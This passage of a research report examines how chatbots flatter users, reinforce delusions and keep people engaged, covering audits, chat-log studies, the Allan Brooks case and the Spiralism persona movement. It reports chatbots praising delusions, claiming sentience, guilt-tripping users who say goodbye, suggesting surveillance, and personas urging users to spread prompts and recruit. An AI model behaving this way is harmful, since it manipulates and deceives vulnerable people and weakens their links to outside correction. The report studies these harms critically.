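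The chatbots behaved worse with these users than with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims. They did worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the chatbots' replies grew more worrying as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok.

A chatbot can harm susceptible users more than others without singling them out. If it agrees with everyone, it will do little harm to a healthy person planning a holiday but a lot to someone who believes the neighbours are sending signals. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise found that the risk was highest when ordinary supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem. To show targeting, researchers would have to find a chatbot behaving differently with susceptible people, as the one trained on simulated ratings did. *When Chatbots Accommodate*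 (2026) offers a way to look for this in companion chatbots by classifying each sign of vulnerability together with the chatbot's reply.

Results can also depend on how researchers reach a model. Most use developer access, which lets a program exchange messages with the model directly. Ordinary users go through an app, which may add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes at Princeton. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with 14 for each combination of model and route. An AI model, Kimi K2, played users drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. For the app conversations, research assistants copied messages between Kimi K2 and the app by hand.

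GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through developer access as it did in the app. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every model to account for the route they used. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. In a conversation about a vaccine conspiracy, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial. This resembles the elaboration that Augustin and colleagues think helps to build delusions.

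GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn in the app. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as almost one flattering behaviour per reply, but the graders scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, so a single instance scored 3 in about a third of replies would produce the same average.

Results also depend on when a test is run. In August 2025, an earlier project used the same 14 opening messages on GPT-5 through developer access and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the Princeton team found that helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure small differences, but such a large reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI had probably changed the model without changing its name.

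### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most earn more when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

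Two of the researchers judged 59 per cent of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 27 per cent on Character.ai and 14 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app, gave no manipulative replies. The researchers' reported average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21 per cent implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 16 per cent offered something interesting to make the user stay. Companions on the five apps therefore appealed to guilt in this way in about 8 per cent of all goodbyes, and to curiosity in about 6 per cent.

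The researchers tested whether these replies kept people talking by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a plain farewell or one of five lines from the audit. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Extra time in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
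|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that people sent up to 14 times as many messages as they did after a plain farewell. The ratio is so large because people sent almost nothing after a plain farewell. The most effective line kept them for about 80 seconds longer.

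Curiosity explained much of that line's effect. The more forceful replies made people angry, and some wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it.

The appeal to curiosity worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not seem to depend on an emotional bond. Guilt might matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. People recognised the appeal to curiosity as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but it did not make them more inclined to quit. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has more reason to have its app appeal to their curiosity than plead with them to stay.

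### Instructions, training or imitation

The audit can't show why the apps behaved this way, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for such replies or training produced them. Flourish sold no paid extras at the time and never tried to hold on to users, which fits the idea that business incentives matter, but one app is weak evidence. On Character.ai, users write the characters themselves, so someone who asks for a jealous boyfriend may get one. The reply in which a companion grabs the user's arm also reads like online role-play, which suggests the model was imitating it.

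The causes are easier to separate when researchers control the set-up. FAR.AI's results show that an instruction is enough to make some models attempt harmful persuasion. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the therapist chatbot behaved well before it was trained on approval and badly afterwards, so the training was enough to cause that change. But the chatbot already agreed too readily with users' political opinions before this training. Its earlier training or its imitation of human text must explain that, and researchers don't know how much each contributes to sycophancy. In the Princeton audit, if both routes used the same underlying model, as OpenAI's documentation implies, something the app added must explain the difference.

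The causes can also work together. A model might learn guilt trips from human writing, and training could then favour the ones that keep people talking. To separate the causes in a companion app, a researcher could send the same goodbye messages with and without the app's instructions, then repeat the test on a version of the model that had not yet been trained on approval. Outside researchers would need the company's help with both comparisons.

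### Can software stand in for a user?

Apart from the goodbye experiments and Kirk and colleagues' study, all these tests used software to play the user. Kirk and colleagues checked how well this works by having GPT-4o imitate each of their participants, using the person's background and stated values. As a group, the imitations ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real people did, but they were much worse at predicting individuals. An imitation that held its own conversations picked the same favourite as the real person 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

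Simulated users responded to flattery about as favorably as people did, but less favorably to chatbots that behaved like friends. This seriously weakens tests of anything like cult recruitment, which relied heavily on attachment to members. A chatbot that could win real people's affection might look harmless when tested only on simulated users.

Simulated conversations can also seem realistic without being typical. Clinicians who rated exchanges from the study of troubled users judged 80 per cent at least broadly plausible and 1 per cent clearly artificial. But the researchers told the simulated users to try to provoke bad replies, so the results probably overstate how often real users get them.

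Simulated targets are even less reliable as evidence about who is susceptible. In the persuasion tests by Liu and colleagues, the four persuaders did better on average with emotionally sensitive targets (3.8 out of 5) than with gullible ones (3.4). This is weak evidence that emotional need matters more than credulity, because the scores mainly reflect how GPT-4o plays a gullible person, and a real one might behave quite differently.

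Short tests will also miss behavior that develops slowly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them, and found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The Princeton conversations stopped after 20 turns, and each began without memory of the others.

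## Chat logs, interviews and usage figures

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, collected the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and one person supplied nearly a third of the messages. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067, more than a hundred times as many as in the Princeton tests.

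The researchers read samples of the logs and chose 28 things to look for, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label every message. As a check, they labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. Gemini's labels matched the majority view 78 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. The table gives the average rate across the 19 people and how many of Gemini's flags the human majority confirmed.

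| Type of message | Share of that side's messages | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
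| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for sentience looks fairly reliable, although it includes a chatbot that writes "I love you" as well as one that says it is conscious. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable, and the human judges often disagreed with each other about it. Moore and colleagues count praise, restatement and grand significance as sycophancy, and found at least one of them in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages, though good listeners also restate what people say. The researchers had no logs from contented users for comparison, so we can't tell how unusual these chatbots were.

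All 19 people treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. When a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. One user first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. About half the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

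Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same stage. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. Affection may keep people talking, much as friendships with members kept recruits coming back. But people already in love with a chatbot will probably both say so and stay longer. The analysis didn't separate differences between people from changes in one person's behaviour, so a few devoted users could account for much of the result.

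Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages and violent thoughts in 82. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent. Gemini labelled the chatbots as encouraging violence in a third of the violent cases, but people confirmed only three of the ten such labels they checked, so the true share may be much lower. In one case, a man who thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. He died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

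These logs can't show how common such conversations are. Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them or their relatives, and journalists referred others after reporting on their cases. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Someone who talked to a chatbot every night without harm would have had little reason to send in a log. Singer's evidence on cults had the same weakness.

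### Who keeps a delusion going

In these logs, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages and users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of the messages to estimate how much a delusional message raised the odds of later ones from either side, and how quickly that effect faded. Their model fitted the logs much worse when they removed the chatbots' effect on users.

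Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but it faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first and lasted nearly twice as long. Overall, the chatbot's earlier messages had the largest effect, which was on its own later messages. On average, a delusional message from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds of another and raised the odds of one from the user by about half.

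A likely reason is that a chatbot works from the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves this out, because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest stated opinion. A real chatbot may instead argue for the delusion even against the user who introduced it.

The order of messages is only indirect evidence of cause. If a user had a frightening week and kept returning to the same fear, delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot could become more frequent without either causing the other. A proper experiment would have to give some people at risk a chatbot that encourages delusions and others one that doesn't, which would be unethical.

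Most of the messages that the researchers could trace to a particular model came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, as Futurism notes. But *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 test conversations from the logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still showed the same kinds of behaviour. A chatbot that responds sensibly at the start of a conversation may do worse when it takes over one that has already gone wrong.

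### Allan Brooks and the number pi

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for years to write emails, find recipes and talk through his feelings after his marriage ended. On 6 May 2025, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. That night he remarked to ChatGPT that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful and told him "You've just pierced the veil" within 36 messages.

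Two days later, ChatGPT said the idea was worth patenting. Brooks and the chatbot, which he called Lawrence, named the idea "chronoarithmics", a kind of mathematics in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT then claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. On 17 May, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking for a black van before he left the house.

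By then Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, hardly eating and sleeping badly. His youngest son told him in tears, "I hate pi." His brother told him to snap out of it. ChatGPT replied sympathetically, listed reasons he wasn't delusional, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

According to Futurism, Brooks asked ChatGPT for its honest opinion of the theory more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it mentioned Leonardo da Vinci. He also sent screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic, and described the theory to Gemini, which said that he would be a modern Einstein if it worked. Unlike people who jump to conclusions, Brooks asked for a great deal of evidence, but most of it came from ChatGPT, whose claims he was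 trying to check.

ChatGPT's responses to his constant doubts are also hard to explain as simple agreement. A chatbot that only agreed with his latest message would have agreed that he might be deluded, but ChatGPT kept defending its earlier claims, as Mehta and colleagues' results would lead us to expect.

The episode ended on 24 May, after dozens of scientists had ignored Brooks's claim to have decoded a message from aliens. He went back to Gemini and this time asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, whether such a discovery could be real. Gemini's answer put the chance at close to zero. He then spent half an hour pasting answers back and forth between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT wrote that it had made everything up.

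The episode lasted 19 days by Milton's count and about three weeks according to other reports. Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words, and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He could still have had a vulnerability that nobody had noticed, and by the end exhaustion and heavy cannabis use may also have affected his judgement. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, so he has a stake in how people explain the episode, but the messages show what ChatGPT told him.

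In April 2025, shortly before his spiral, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to draw on a user's past conversations. A screenwriter named Small, who went through a similar experience, told CBS News that many other people's spirals began around then. More personal replies could well have contributed, but other changes or the growing number of people using ChatGPT could also explain the timing.

### What drew people in, and what got them out

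Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people from an online community for those who had been through such spirals. Many of the people in the log study also gave interviews to this team, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Most of the users began with practical tasks, such as writing or work projects, and drifted into emotional support, role-play or grand theories. The people McIlwain studied, by contrast, were already looking for a spiritual movement when they approached one. But several of the chatbot users had wanted something more from life. One said that the chatbot appealed to a longing for "discovery and visibility and validation", and another mentioned a midlife crisis. Barker's recruits also remembered wanting "something" without knowing what it was.

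Once involved, some users came to see the chatbot as an intellectual authority or as a conscious being that they loved. Others felt they had a task to carry out. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a man called James told NPR that he had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He kept the plan secret from the company in case it shut the chatbot down. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how far he had taken it, so they had little chance to object.

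James came out of his spiral when he read about Brooks in the *New York Times* and recognised his own story. In both cases, information from outside the conversation ended the spiral. But Brooks dismissed his brother's warning, and other interviewees rejected their families' concerns. It may have helped that nobody was accusing James of anything when he read the article, and that Brooks had chosen to ask Gemini himself. Two cases can't establish that, and people still in a spiral are unlikely to volunteer for such interviews.

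Some people who left a spiral kept using chatbots. In the team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, one person says they won't stop using chatbots because chatbots make them so productive. Another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Members of Human Line, a support group of about 200 people, told NPR that they valued talking to people who disagreed with them and didn't answer instantly.

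### A mission without a movement

Much of this resembles cult recruitment. Brooks received constant praise and then a mission to save the world's computer systems, and he had less and less time for his family. Each step made the next seem reasonable, as it did for Colin. By the time Brooks wrote to intelligence agencies, he had filled out a patent application and paid for a better version of ChatGPT because the chatbot said he would need it.

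Brooks withdrew from other people largely because the conversation filled his days. ChatGPT offered to help him win his brother over, whereas Hare Krishna asked recruits to leave their families. Some chatbots did more to cut users off from criticism. In one of the 19 logs, the user brought up articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the chatbot's claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. This is close to what Singer called a closed system of logic.

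People also stood to lose different things by leaving. Colin would have lost his home, income and friends if he had left the meditation group. Brooks kept his home and his children, but the humiliation of having been wrong left him with suicidal thoughts. For many people, the heaviest losses came from continuing to use the chatbot. A co-founder of the support group told Michigan Public that his marriage ended after his wife began using ChatGPT to talk to spirits. People who love a chatbot, however, lose a companion when they leave it.

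These users had no group of believers around them. Brooks's friends encouraged him for a while, but they didn't move in with him or correct his doctrine, which didn't exist until he developed it with ChatGPT. Other users ended up with different beliefs, from telepathy to a new religion. This partly fits Chandra and colleagues' prediction that users of the same chatbot will come to hold different beliefs. But all 19 logs included talk of awakening, consciousness or similar themes, and some users have gone on to share a belief system.

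There was also no recruiter trying to gain a follower. Moore said in *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that the problem was less "the evil AI" than a mismatch between how developers train chatbots and how people use them. A hidden aim is hard to identify, so whether this counts as manipulation depends on the second half of this report's definition, exploiting a weakness in judgement.

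### How many users are at risk

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. It also estimates that 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in both groups.

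These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused psychosis or mania, both of which existed long before chatbots. More than a million people a year develop schizophrenia or a related disorder, according to Columbia Magazine. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users make up about a tenth of the world's population, so if they are typical, around 100,000 of them would develop such a disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect. Mania can also make people talk more, which might lead them to use a chatbot because it is available at any hour.

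Some of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI warns that detecting rare conditions produces false alarms. Suppose 50 users in every 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of the other users, that adds about 30 people, for a total of 70, or 0.07 per cent of all users. More than four in ten of the flagged users would then be false alarms.

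The estimate could also miss people like Brooks, because it covers possible mental health emergencies and OpenAI treats isolated delusions as less severe. A man who discusses number theory calmly might not appear to be in an emergency until he shows more obvious signs, such as watching for black vans. To find out whether ChatGPT causes psychosis, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people before and after they start. The researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the reported cases involved people already close to serious illness.

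Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied a wider range of problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or let Claude make a personal decision for them. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

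Some of the worst conversations resembled the logs from the support group. Claude endorsed users' stories of persecution and their claims to a grand spiritual identity, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED". Other users called it "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. These users gave the chatbot a role that cult leaders usually claim for themselves.

Anthropic's rate is a share of conversations and OpenAI's is a share of people, so the two are not comparable. A person who has 20 conversations a week has about 1,000 a year, so a rate of one in 1,000 conversations could affect many more than one user in 1,000 over a year. The number would be far lower if the same people kept having the bad conversations. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see a belief growing from one chat to the next. They mostly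 measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people were leaving ratings. The riskier conversations also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual, which suggests that training chatbots on user approval could encourage them. But some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

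## Spiralism: a belief system spread by chatbots and their users

Brooks and most of the people in the chat logs developed their beliefs alone with a chatbot. But in the spring of 2025, people who had never met began posting very similar ideas online, along with instructions for getting other chatbots to express them. They wrote that chatbots were waking up, deserved rights and could reveal hidden truths about consciousness, and they often used the image of a spiral. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, named this belief system Spiralism, and it is the closest known case of AI recruiting people.

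### Reading Reddit by hand

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a search through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had apparently become psychotic. Lopez searched by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She concluded that most of the users she found had not lost touch with reality to the point of psychosis, but they were posting on behalf of a "persona", a named character that their chatbot played and that claimed to be self-aware.

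In the typical case, the user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto written mostly by the chatbot. Users called the pair of user and persona a "dyad" and signed posts with both names. They posted less and less about their earlier interests. In June the pair began a project, such as a website, a mystical treatise or a campaign for AI rights. By July some users posted almost nothing of their own and copied messages back and forth so that two personas could talk to each other. Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that she arranged the stages partly to make a clear story.

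Many projects involved passing on the persona. Users shared "seeds", prompts of a paragraph or two that lead another chatbot to adopt a similar persona. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Users also made "spores", which record the details of a particular persona so that someone can recreate it in a different model.

Lopez at first called the projects "a very consistent development". In *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 article for the nonprofit CivAI, she put the share of cases that involved them at about 30 per cent. If that applies to the 115 cases she had recorded by September 2025, about 35 people took on such projects, which is still a lot given how much work they did for a chatbot.

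One exchange between two personas was in base64, a code that anyone can reverse. When Lopez decoded it, she found a plan with a section headed "Recruitment". Newcomers would get a one-page introduction and a small first task, which was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report what happened. A cult recruiter might well begin the same way, but Lopez does not report that anyone carried out the plan.

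### Ten thousand cases, more or less

Lopez guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases in all, and said she was "not at all confident" of this. Later articles repeated the upper figure. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 10,000 and calls it uncertain, but Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, wrote that Lopez had counted 10,000 cases. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so her range is equivalent to between one user in 400,000 and one in 80,000.

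Any estimate of the number of believers depends on what share of them post about their beliefs. One reader of Lopez's article pointed out that most people write little or nothing online. If believers are no different, the accounts she found could represent more than a million people. If the personas push their users to post, most believers would be visible and the total would be closer to a few thousand. Lopez thought perhaps 30 per cent of the accounts were new, which favours the lower number, although some of those users may have had older accounts under other names.

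### The model that started most cases

Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o. OpenAI released this model in May 2024, but she found almost nothing like Spiralism before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The rise began before the unusually sycophantic update of late April that many people blamed, and she suspected an update of 27 March instead. Pollak, in *Spiralware*, thinks the likely causes were GPT-4o's sycophancy and the 10 April update that let ChatGPT draw on past chats. The two updates came only two weeks apart, and users often reported an awakening some time after it happened, so a search of Reddit posts can't show which change mattered most.

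OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Some users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and their campaign got the model back for paying customers within days. An OpenAI employee said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. According to CivAI, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals by March 2026.

OpenAI shut GPT-4o down for good on 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which reports that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, and others tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Posts about Spiralism then fell sharply, according to TechRepublic,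 yet in August 2026 about half of Lopez's original accounts were still active and devoted to it.

The decline suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-4o kept many people involved. People often abandon Reddit accounts and lose interest in fads, and nobody compared these accounts with similar ones that had nothing to do with GPT-4o. Most of Barker's joiners also left within two years, even though the Unification Church still existed. The other half of Lopez's accounts show that Spiralism can outlast the model that started it.

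### Who became involved

Lopez names three things that seemed to predict who became involved: heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics; mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury; and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. She was surprised that sexual or romantic role-play with AI did not seem to matter. Otherwise, she found all sorts of people, including grandmothers, teenage boys, homeless addicts and successful software developers.

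These are impressions, because Lopez published no counts and had no comparison group. Suppose 40 per cent of the accounts mentioned heavy cannabis use. That would not suggest a link with spiralism if the same share of other Reddit users who write about AI also mentioned it. Even a random sample of 115 cases would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample was not random. Lopez could also see only what people chose to reveal about their health and drug use.

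The link with mysticism is especially hard to judge because Lopez found people by looking for mystical posts. Someone who believed their chatbot was conscious but discussed it in plain language would have been easier to miss. The link is still plausible, because Spiralism has a recognisable outlook and so, like the Eastern movements McIlwain studied, may appeal mainly to people who already partly share that outlook.

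Some users did not seek this out. Small, the screenwriter, was using ChatGPT for her scripts when it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes", according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). She thought this was crazy, but the chatbot kept making such claims, including that she was 42,000 years old, and after enough repetition she began to think it might be true.

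Another person, who commented on Lopez's article, had heard about the personas and wanted to study them. The commenter describes passing transcripts between several chatbots, then having boundless energy from April to late June, eating and sleeping little, and being convinced that everything was connected. Other readers said this sounded like mania, and the commenter partly agreed. To break the spell, the commenter would think "The moon is cheese" as a reminder that a chatbot will agree with anything.

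### Lofland and Stark's conditions

Spiralism meets some of the seven conditions that Lofland and Stark proposed for full conversion, but the evidence for several is thin.

| Condition | Evidence from Spiralism |
|---|---|
| Tension | Some users mention depression or other troubles, but nobody has measured how common these were |
| Religious outlook | Met by many, if Lopez's impression is right |
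| Seeking | Some users pasted in prompts meant to awaken a persona, while others were using ChatGPT for everyday tasks |
| Turning point | Unknown |
| Bond with a member | A strong bond, but with the persona and not with another believer |
| Weak outside ties | Some users withdrew from other people, possibly only after the persona appeared |
| Intensive interaction | Frequent with the persona, slight with other believers |

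The chatbot's persona takes the place of friends in the group. Users commonly described their persona as a lover, a friend or a brother. Like the Nichiren Shoshu member who looked after a newcomer, the persona answered questions and suggested ways to spread the message, but it had no fellow believers to introduce.

Users made little effort to find such people themselves. Lopez found that many of their Reddit forums had about ten subscribers, posts only from the forum's creator, and hardly any votes. Users were mainly absorbed in their own AI. Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* found more contact, with many believers working together through Reddit and the chat service Discord. Both accounts may be accurate, since Lopez searched mostly on Reddit and would have missed conversations in private Discord groups.

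Hostility from outsiders may have strengthened some users' attachment to their personas. CivAI quotes a user with depression who had been open about their AI on a ChatGPT forum, where people bullied them. This user had come to talk to almost nobody but AI, which never judged them. Hare Krishna had to ask recruits to give up their outside ties, but strangers online did much to drive this user away from other people.

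The closest precedent is the UFO cult whose recruits joined without close ties to members, but those recruits were already seekers and joined an existing group. Someone like Small had no group to join and little reason to look for one. If cases like hers are common, a bond with a chatbot can help draw people into a belief system, as bonds with members did in cults. Lofland and Stark's full converts also worked for the group every day, but only a minority of Spiralists seem to have taken on anything similar.

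### Whether to call it a cult

According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, Lopez rejected the word "cult", arguing that the AI systems are not acting in a coordinated way and that people are organising themselves around their conversations with them. Others use it. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes a "cult-like community" that formed as people with similar visions found each other online. In *Part Two*, a podcast episode about chatbots as cult leaders, the host argues that companies' design decisions have let chatbots recreate the dynamics of a cult leader by accident.

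Lopez and the podcast are partly discussing different things. Lopez is referring to the organisation, or the lack of one, while the podcast is about what happens between one user and one chatbot. Someone can be as devoted to a persona as to a guru, even if the persona has no other followers.

Spiralism partly fits this report's definition of a cult. Many Spiralists are devoted, and Lopez accuses most of the personas of exploitation by calling them "parasitic". But Spiralists hardly form a group. Each user follows a different persona, nobody can settle doctrine or expel anyone, and Lopez was unsure how far the personas shared an ideology. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, calls Spiralism "oddly under-attended" for an evangelical movement.

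Lopez's conclusion is therefore right, although her reason is not the best one. People have often organised themselves around a teacher who did little to organise them, and the result could still be a cult. The better reason is that several thousand people, each with a private teacher, don't form a cult. The neutral term "new religious movement" has the same problem, because it also implies members who are connected to each other. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, asks whether AI could be the start of a new kind of religious movement, which might include one with a single member.

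### Recruiting, mirroring or copying

If a persona only mirrors its user, its ideas should depend on what the user brings to the conversation. A persona that recruits should lead users towards ideas and actions they had not been considering, and keep trying when they resist.

Simple mirroring can't explain where the spirals came from. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a woman whose partner began using ChatGPT to organise his day. Within weeks it was calling him a "spiral starchild". This was in May 2025, four months before Lopez published her article, so he cannot have got the idea from her. Lopez adds that some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. When Anthropic let copies of Claude talk to each other, the conversations often drifted into mysticism and sometimes filled with spiral emojis. Lopez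 later drew similar talk from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, according to TechRepublic.

But chatbots can share a theme without sharing a purpose. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, which includes a lot of mysticism and science fiction about machines becoming conscious. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots are probably just copying cultish language from that text.

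Users also did much to steer the chatbots. TechRepublic cites a report in The Verge that traced Spiralism largely to long, personal conversations in which people asked chatbots about their identity or beliefs. It also describes Anthropic research in which emotional confessions and philosophical questions about a model's identity drew models away from their usual assistant character much more than conversations about coding and writing did. Lopez thought that personas hostile to Spiralism were following their users' own opinions.

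Even the posting may need no special explanation. A reader called nostalgebraist replied to Lopez that anyone who thought a conscious being was trapped and in trouble would want to help it, and that this looks more like misguided altruism than parasitism. Lopez answered that many users were also motivated by a self-importance that the AI had given them. Another reader thought they had been self-important all along. Nobody has the evidence about these users from before they met their personas that would be needed to settle this.

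It is also possible that Spiralism spreads like a chain letter, without any user or persona intending it. According to The Week, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, told Rolling Stone that users and personas together develop texts that recreate the same kind of personality when pasted into a chatbot. Among thousands of such texts, those that include a request to share them will tend to spread furthest.

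However, copying may explain only a small share of the cases. Suppose 1,000 people develop a persona without seeing anyone else's prompt, and each case leads on average to 0.2 more. Those 200 new cases lead to 40 others, and so on, until the total reaches 1,250. Four-fifths of the cases would then have come directly from the model. The figure of 0.2 is invented, but posts that almost nobody read probably didn't produce many converts. CivAI also says that the behaviour usually seemed to appear without a seed, but in the few transcripts that Lopez had seen in 2025, users had often started with one.

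The most useful evidence would be complete transcripts, along with the user's settings and anything the chatbot had stored from earlier chats. These would show who first mentioned awakening and who first suggested telling other people. When Lopez wrote her article, she had only one transcript that seemed complete. The user pasted in a seed, and the persona that appeared pushed him, rather aggressively in her view, into a project that seems to have involved spreading more seeds. He said this took 24 hours. But Lopez didn't know what instructions or memories his ChatGPT already had.

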